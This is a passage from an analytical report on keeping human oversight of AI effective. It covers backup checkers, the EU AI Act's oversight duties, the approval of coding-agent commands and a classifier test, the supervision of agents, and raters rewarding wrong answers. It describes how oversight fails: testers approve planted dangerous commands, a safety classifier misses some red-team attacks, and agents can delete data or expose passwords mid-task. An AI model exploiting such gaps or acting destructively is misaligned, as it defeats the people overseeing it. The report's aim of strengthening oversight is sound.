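A requirement also works without an estimate of how often outages will happen, and few employers have enough experience to make one. It still protects customers if errors are more common during outages, perhaps because the software update that disabled the checker also introduced bugs. An attacker could get around it by using a kind of error it does not cover, or by making more attempts than people can inspect.

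The skill staff need rises steeply with the target detection rate. To detect 99% of errors without the checker, at a 5% false-alarm rate, they would need 6.3 times the skill that the employer with the medium checker maintains. For targets this high, other kinds of protection may be much cheaper.

### Alternatives to a reserve of human skill

A second automatic checker can take over when the first one fails. Suppose the staff alone detect half of all errors and the target is 90%, both at a 5% false-alarm rate. The backup then has to add 5.85 units of d′ squared, so it needs a d′ of about 2.4. Such a checker would detect only 78% of errors on its own, but it would reach the target in combination with the staff. It must keep working when the main checker fails, and it must make different mistakes from the staff. A backup that runs on the same servers as the main checker could fail at the same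 moment, and one that uses the same incorrect reference material as the staff could miss the same errors.

A second person can provide the extra check instead. If two reviewers judge independently and each detects half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, together they will detect 75% of errors. But if the employer holds back everything that either reviewer flags, the false-alarm rate rises to nearly 10%. The employer could in principle detect the same 75% with only a 5% false-alarm rate by combining how suspicious each reviewer is of each item.

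EDPS distinguishes two ways of using a second reviewer. One reviewer can check the other's decision, or both can decide without seeing the other's view. Deciding separately better prevents one person's mistake from influencing the other, and the calculation above depends on avoiding that influence. Either way, the employer needs up to twice as many hours of review, when output may already be growing faster than the staff can read it.

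During an outage, the employer can also apply a stricter threshold for letting work through. If it accepts a false-alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, the skill needed to detect 90% of errors falls by almost half, from 8.31 to 4.26 units. But reviewers would then hold up 200 of every 1,000 sound items instead of 50. That may be acceptable for a day of software changes, but it would be much harder to accept for hospital patients waiting for a diagnosis.

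The most extreme option is to suspend the service, so that no work gets through. A company can usually postpone a new feature until its checker is running again, so it may need few or no people in reserve to check that work. But a hospital cannot postpone emergency care, and delaying an urgent security fix may leave a company's customers exposed. An employer that plans to suspend a service should decide in advance which work can wait and who has the authority to suspend the service. Otherwise, reviewers may have to choose between approving work they cannot judge and halting the business without permission.

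### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. These include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 applies mainly to the companies that develop the systems. They must design them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

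- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- stop it safely.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, Article 14 also requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration and border control are exempt.

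Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. The organisations must also monitor each system and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties, and 2 August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. An organisation should check the current timetable before assuming that either article already binds it.

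Neither article sets a minimum amount of practice, a test or a detection rate. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how people stay competent when AI does the routine work, or how to verify their competence for a period when an automatic checker is unavailable. A bank could appoint a loan officer who is fully competent at the time but has lost much of that skill five years later. The reactor rules address this by requiring operators to prove their competence again every year.

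The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may not achieve much either, since training and instructions have not prevented the bias in experiments. The requirement to give overseers authority is more practical. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three groups, which received different levels of help. EDPS reports that advisers could formally override the program, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Under Article 26, an office like this would have trouble arguing that its advisers had the necessary authority and support.

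Overseers who have competence and authority may still not use them to protect the people affected. In experiments that EDPS also describes, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias than from one that was not. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

### Can oversight rules make bad systems acceptable?

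*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and identifies two problems. First, according to the available evidence, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them, such as recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Second, the promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms. Officials can reassure the public that a person makes the final decision, and the agency and the vendor can blame that person when something goes wrong.

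Australia's Robodebt scheme, which EDPS describes, illustrates the first problem and probably the second. Between 2016 and 2019, the scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent debt notices when the two did not match. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, under targets that rewarded volume over accuracy. More skilled reviewers would not have helped much while those targets remained.

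Green would move the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. This would prevent some harm that a reviewer could only try to catch later, but it would also delay useful systems, and the public could still approve a bad one.

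EDPS accepts much of this criticism but still sees a role for human oversight as one safeguard among several. It argues that organisations must not use overseers to compensate for a defective system, and should test the system thoroughly before anyone relies on it. EDPS also summarises a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux, who assumes that overseers will sometimes be incompetent, biased or badly motivated. He would have organisations justify their use of the system, rotate overseers, involve several people in decisions, limit each body's powers, let affected people go to court, and publish the results of tests of the oversight itself.

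Laux and Green both want institutions to produce evidence that oversight works. Institutions can get some of that evidence by planting errors for overseers to catch when there is an agreed right answer, such as the correct amount of a debt. This method is much less useful when people disagree about which decision is fair.

Good test results would also address only the first of Green's objections. A caseworker who finds nine of every ten wrong debt notices is competent, but if half of all notices are wrong, the agency should withdraw the system. Reviewers' corrections are useful evidence for that decision if the agency counts them and someone outside the team that bought the system can see the total.

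## Which oversight roles still work

Practice and testing can keep people competent, but some oversight roles are of little use even when a competent person fills them. A useful role must also leave enough time for the work, add something that a machine check does not, and attract able successors.

People who review every item usually run out of time before people in other oversight roles do. Reviewing every item still works where the items are few and important and the reviewer notices things that AI misses, as many referees of natural-science papers do.

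An auditor who checks a sample of the AI's work has enough time, because the sample need not grow with the output. Sampling suits faults that are fairly common and do little harm individually, but it will probably miss a rare, disastrous one.

The fallback operator is worth keeping where the work cannot wait, as in emergency care, provided the employer pays for regular practice without the machine. An employer that can suspend the service or switch to a second machine may not need a fallback operator.

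### Approving what an agent does

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line. A coding agent's finished program may look sound even if the agent deleted a database or exposed a password while writing it. Someone therefore has to supervise the agent's actions as well as its output. Many coding agents ask for the user's permission before they run a command.

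Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic commissioned a better test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that decides which commands to block.

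| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89.0%. Together they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers add about half a percentage point. They refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their refusals had been unrelated to the classifier's decisions, they would have refused about 16.

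The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic also used these results to justify making the classifier the default. It gives no false-alarm rates, so nobody can calculate d′ from the results. But low stakes do not explain why testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

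Users are much more demanding about larger decisions, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections may be mistaken, but people who reject that many plans are probably reading them.

*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers by Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), also found little scrutiny of individual actions, with 64% of respondents often approving at least one type of action without looking closely. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, so developers who were careful with code were not reliably careful with actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%). This gap remained when Wu and colleagues accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which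 they needed to check because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

### How supervision changes with experience

More experienced Claude Code users approve fewer actions one by one but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does before it stops.

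Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users stop checking each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who approve each action have less need to interrupt, because they can correct the agent by refusing an action. People who persist for 750 sessions may also have been different to begin with from those who gave up.

Supervisors seem to spend more effort keeping agents on the task than preventing damage. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task, and 34% because it was about to run a risky command.

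Records from outside the company show a similar pattern of interruptions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers had agreed to share. These developers interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46%, so most of their supervision came after the agent had stopped.

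The two sources differ on how often agents ask for help. Anthropic found that Claude paused for clarification more often than people interrupted it, particularly on complex tasks, whereas Baumann and colleagues found that agents rarely asked. Baumann and colleagues' data covers several companies' agents, but most of it comes from Claude Code, so the choice of product probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

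Experience with agents does not seem to make people better at finding hidden faults. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each worked on six programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the provided checks did not catch, and participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five.

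Programming skill helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although the study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Participants' prior experience with agents made no detectable difference.

An obvious failure made people more alert, but apparently not for long. Participants fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but in one of 11 when a faultless task came in between. The samples are small, but a single success may be enough to make people relax.

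A supervisor also needs time to act. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) notes that control may return to users only after the agent has completed a consequential action. One engineer described in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agents at once and checks on them when needed, so an agent could do a lot before the engineer looks. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its platform are irreversible, which is still about 8,000 in every million.

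Many developers would prefer to make fewer, more important decisions. In *Hedwig* (2026), 11 of 21 experienced users wanted agents to check in at key milestones. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that people oversee the agent's goals and permissions instead of approving single actions. Some developers already work this way. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it, watched it and reviewed the result.

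Live supervision is therefore a weak safeguard when people must approve hundreds of commands. Having them judge a few plans instead is more promising, but no comparable experiment has yet measured how many dangerous plans they catch.

### Do agents push people out of the loop?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually makes people worse at it. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can follow, so users approve requests out of habit and rely on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan exactly. They also lose their skill and lose track of what is happening, as Bainbridge warned about plant operators.

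This argument combines two problems with different remedies. The testers who refused fewer commands late in a session were probably tired or used to approving, and a break might have helped them. Loss of skill develops more slowly and requires practice to reverse. The evidence for it is weaker, since the colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lost skill.

Mitchell and colleagues propose six kinds of remedy:

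- *Strategic friction*: users record their own view before they see the agent's, or answer a question such as what evidence would change their mind.
- *Decision design*: the agent works freely within set limits and presents related changes together, while programs check whatever needs no judgement.
- *Behavioural monitoring*: the employer plants known errors and watches for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
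- *Training*: people regularly do the work without AI and learn to notice when their attention is slipping.
- *Scheduling*: breaks, shifts and rotation limit how long anyone supervises.
- *Role design*: overseers have the relevant expertise, do not benefit from approving the work, and have no targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

Some of these remedies conflict, and nobody has tested all six together. Asking reviewers more questions at the moment of approval could add to the fatigue the questions are meant to prevent, so this friction helps only if the agent asks for few decisions. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may dislike systems that discourage over-reliance.

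Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan is under way. They also doubt that better explanations would solve the problem, since users rarely study explanations closely and may trust the agent more because of them, even when they are wrong.

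Commercial pressure is another obstacle. Anthropic reports that business customers using its automatic approval complete about 25% more pull requests, so employers that require pauses and breaks may lose some of that gain. The two positions still overlap, because Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues want programs to take over checks that need no judgement. They disagree mainly about how much of the remaining work people can safely stop watching.

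### Does a specifier need to be able to do the work?

Specifiers decide what an agent should achieve and what counts as success. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and judged who made each decision. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

Knowing the subject mattered more than being a programmer. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations succeeded 34% of the time and everyone else 29%, by a strict measure that required evidence such as passing tests. Success rose more steeply with expertise in the task, from 15% for novices to between 28% and 33% for people at intermediate level or above. An accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert here if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must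 enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

The model inferred the user's expertise from the conversation, partly from whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well may have made the user look more expert. Work can also pass its tests and still have hidden faults, since every hidden defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed its checks.

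In that experiment programming skill did matter, because participants had to find faults in the code. The accountant can compare the script's totals with accounts known to be correct, but may not notice that the script also lets anyone in the company read the salary file. Baumann and colleagues found that code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.8 times as many security problems per line as code that people wrote themselves. A specifier can therefore do without the skills of the trade only if someone or something else checks for faults the specification doesn't cover.

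Specifiers also rarely finish describing the task before the work begins. The most common kind of user in SWE-chat kept the same goal throughout but corrected the agent's work in detail. Many people notice a requirement only when they see a draft that lacks it, so a specifier who never looks at the output will leave some requirements out.

The supply of specifiers may be easier to maintain than the supply of reviewers. Most of the gain from expertise came between the novice and intermediate levels, which suggests that specifiers often need only a working knowledge of the subject. But the accountant probably learned the reconciliation rules by reconciling accounts, so automating all of that work could eventually cause a shortage of specifiers too.

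### When a model knows more than its raters

Developers use people's ratings to train models to give answers people prefer. This works as long as raters can recognise the better answer. If they can't, they may reward whatever looks better, such as fluent writing or a confident tone.

Suppose raters compare a correct answer with a wrong one that reads better, and they notice the error 40% of the time. When they miss it, they choose the wrong answer, so training rewards the wrong answer in 60% of these pairs. Adding raters lowers accuracy further, because a majority of three independent raters would choose the correct answer only 35% of the time. If each rater noticed the error 60% of the time, the majority would be right 65% of the time. A developer might not see the problem in overall accuracy, since the same raters may do very well on easy questions.

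Ordinary users can become raters without intending to if developers treat their approval as a sign of success. Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which tired users approve smooth, confident summaries, training then produces more of them, and careful checking becomes less likely. They do not show that this has happened. But Dissanayake and colleagues found that users were confident in most of the faulty programs they handed over. If their approval had been used as a reward, it would have reinforced the defects.

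Mitchell and colleagues would use human approval in training only if developers also audited it against independent measures of how well people were checking. One such measure could be how many planted errors people catch. Developers can also give raters AI assistance, though research on scalable oversight has found mixed results, or replace raters with a program when one can score the work.

Raters are still useful when their own preferences set the standard. A model may know far more medicine than a patient, but the patient is still the better judge of whether an explanation was clear or a reply felt cold. The patient would be a poor judge of the diagnosis, and may even rate a wrong one highly because the explanation was clear, so developers need to ask about the explanation and the diagnosis separately.

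### What a signature is worth

A signatory can take responsibility for a result without being able to find errors in it. Suppose a company signs for 10,000 AI-written documents a year, and 1% of them contain a fault that costs a customer $5,000. The expected damage is $50 per document, so the company can charge that amount and compensate every affected customer, even if it can't recognise a single fault. Compensation doesn't reduce the number of faulty documents, which is still 100 a year.

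Liability reduces the number of faults only if it leads the signatory to pay for better work or better checking. If a competent checker costs $10 per document and would save $25 in damages by catching half of the faults, the signatory should hire one. If no such checker exists, the signature serves only as insurance.

Even as insurance, a signature works only if the signatory has a reasonable estimate of the error rate, perhaps from a sampling audit, and enough money to pay for the errors. A salaried developer who signs for a change that exposes a million customers' records cannot compensate those customers, so the employer has to cover the loss. Money cannot undo some harms, such as a death after a wrong diagnosis.

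The signatory must also be able to refuse. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control when it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm. An employee who must sign 200 documents a day, and would lose their job for refusing any, makes the process look safer to outsiders without making it safer. A signatory who can refuse has some influence even without the expertise to check the work, because they can demand evidence that someone else has checked it.

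Separating signing from reviewing also helps. People who contribute to the Linux kernel take responsibility for their patches but want the project to accept them, so they have a reason to overlook problems. A reviewer who gains nothing from a patch is in a better position to object to it.

### Who gets the remaining work

Pay for these roles may rise or fall, depending on which tasks AI takes over. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two clerical jobs that seemed doomed when computers arrived. Over about four decades, the wages of accounting clerks rose by 39% while their employment fell by 32%. The wages of inventory clerks fell by 13% while their employment grew by 175%.

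Autor and Thompson attribute the difference to the kind of task that computers removed. Software took over filing and basic arithmetic from accounting clerks, leaving them with difficult reconciliations that fewer people could do. Scanners and inventory systems took over the tracking and pricing that had required training, leaving inventory clerks mainly to count and stock goods. Across 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018, wages rose by 18% when the expertise a job required rose by one standard deviation. They measured expertise by how specialised the vocabulary in each job's task descriptions was.

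The effect on reviewers' jobs depends on which checks AI takes over. If AI corrects the cross-references in a contract and leaves the disputed clauses to a lawyer, reviewers will probably become fewer and better paid. If AI judges the clauses and a person only confirms that the file is complete, many more people could do the job for less money. But neither pay nor employment shows how many errors reviewers catch. A company could employ many people to approve an AI's commands and get very little protection from them.

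It may also be worth keeping people in some roles even if machines make fewer errors. Some patients would rather hear bad news from a doctor, and many people believe that only a human should sentence someone to prison. Preferences like the patients' can change as machines improve. A moral objection to machine sentencing is more likely to last if it concerns who makes the decision than if it rests on machines being inaccurate or hard to understand. Either objection is a reason to have a human judge, but neither shows that the judge catches mistakes, so a court might also need an automatic check of the sentence.

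Others expect AI to take over evaluation too, and much of the recent evidence supports them. AI reviewers already outperform people on some measures. A stronger version of this view is that human oversight will become obsolete once developers can reliably make AI do what people want. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such reliability, and that users' needs sometimes conflict, so no system can meet them all.

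Automatic checkers still miss things. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack its classifier with synthetic examples, and the classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. The experiment with testers suggests that a person approving each command would catch few of the missed examples. People contributed more by studying the failures together and changing the classifier, which Gaube and colleagues would call systemic oversight. AI may eventually do this work too, but it is a better use of people's time than approving commands.

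### The seven roles compared

| Role | Works if | Stops working if | Where this can be seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer of every item | There is time to read each item, and the reviewer finds faults that AI misses | Output outgrows reading time, or the machine finds everything the reviewer would | Refereeing natural-science papers |
| Sampling auditor | Faults are fairly common and reversible, and somebody acts on the findings | A single rare fault can do lasting damage | Routine software changes |
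| Live supervisor | Decisions are few and important, and come before the action | The agent acts before anyone can respond, or the supervisor approves out of habit | Coding agents: plans compared with single commands |
| Fallback operator | The operator practises and passes tests without the machine | A backup machine or a safe shutdown covers every failure | Nuclear plants |
| Specifier | The person knows the subject, looks at drafts, and has someone else check for hidden faults | AI works out what people want more accurately than they can state or correct it | Accountants commissioning scripts |
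| Rater | The rater recognises the better answer, or their own preference is the standard | Raters choose wrong answers more often than right ones, or a program can score the work | Mathematics, where proof checkers can replace raters of proofs |
| Signatory | The signatory can refuse, can pay for the damage, and pays for competent checking | Refusal is impossible, or the harm is too great to compensate | The Linux kernel, where contributors answer for AI-written patches and others review them |
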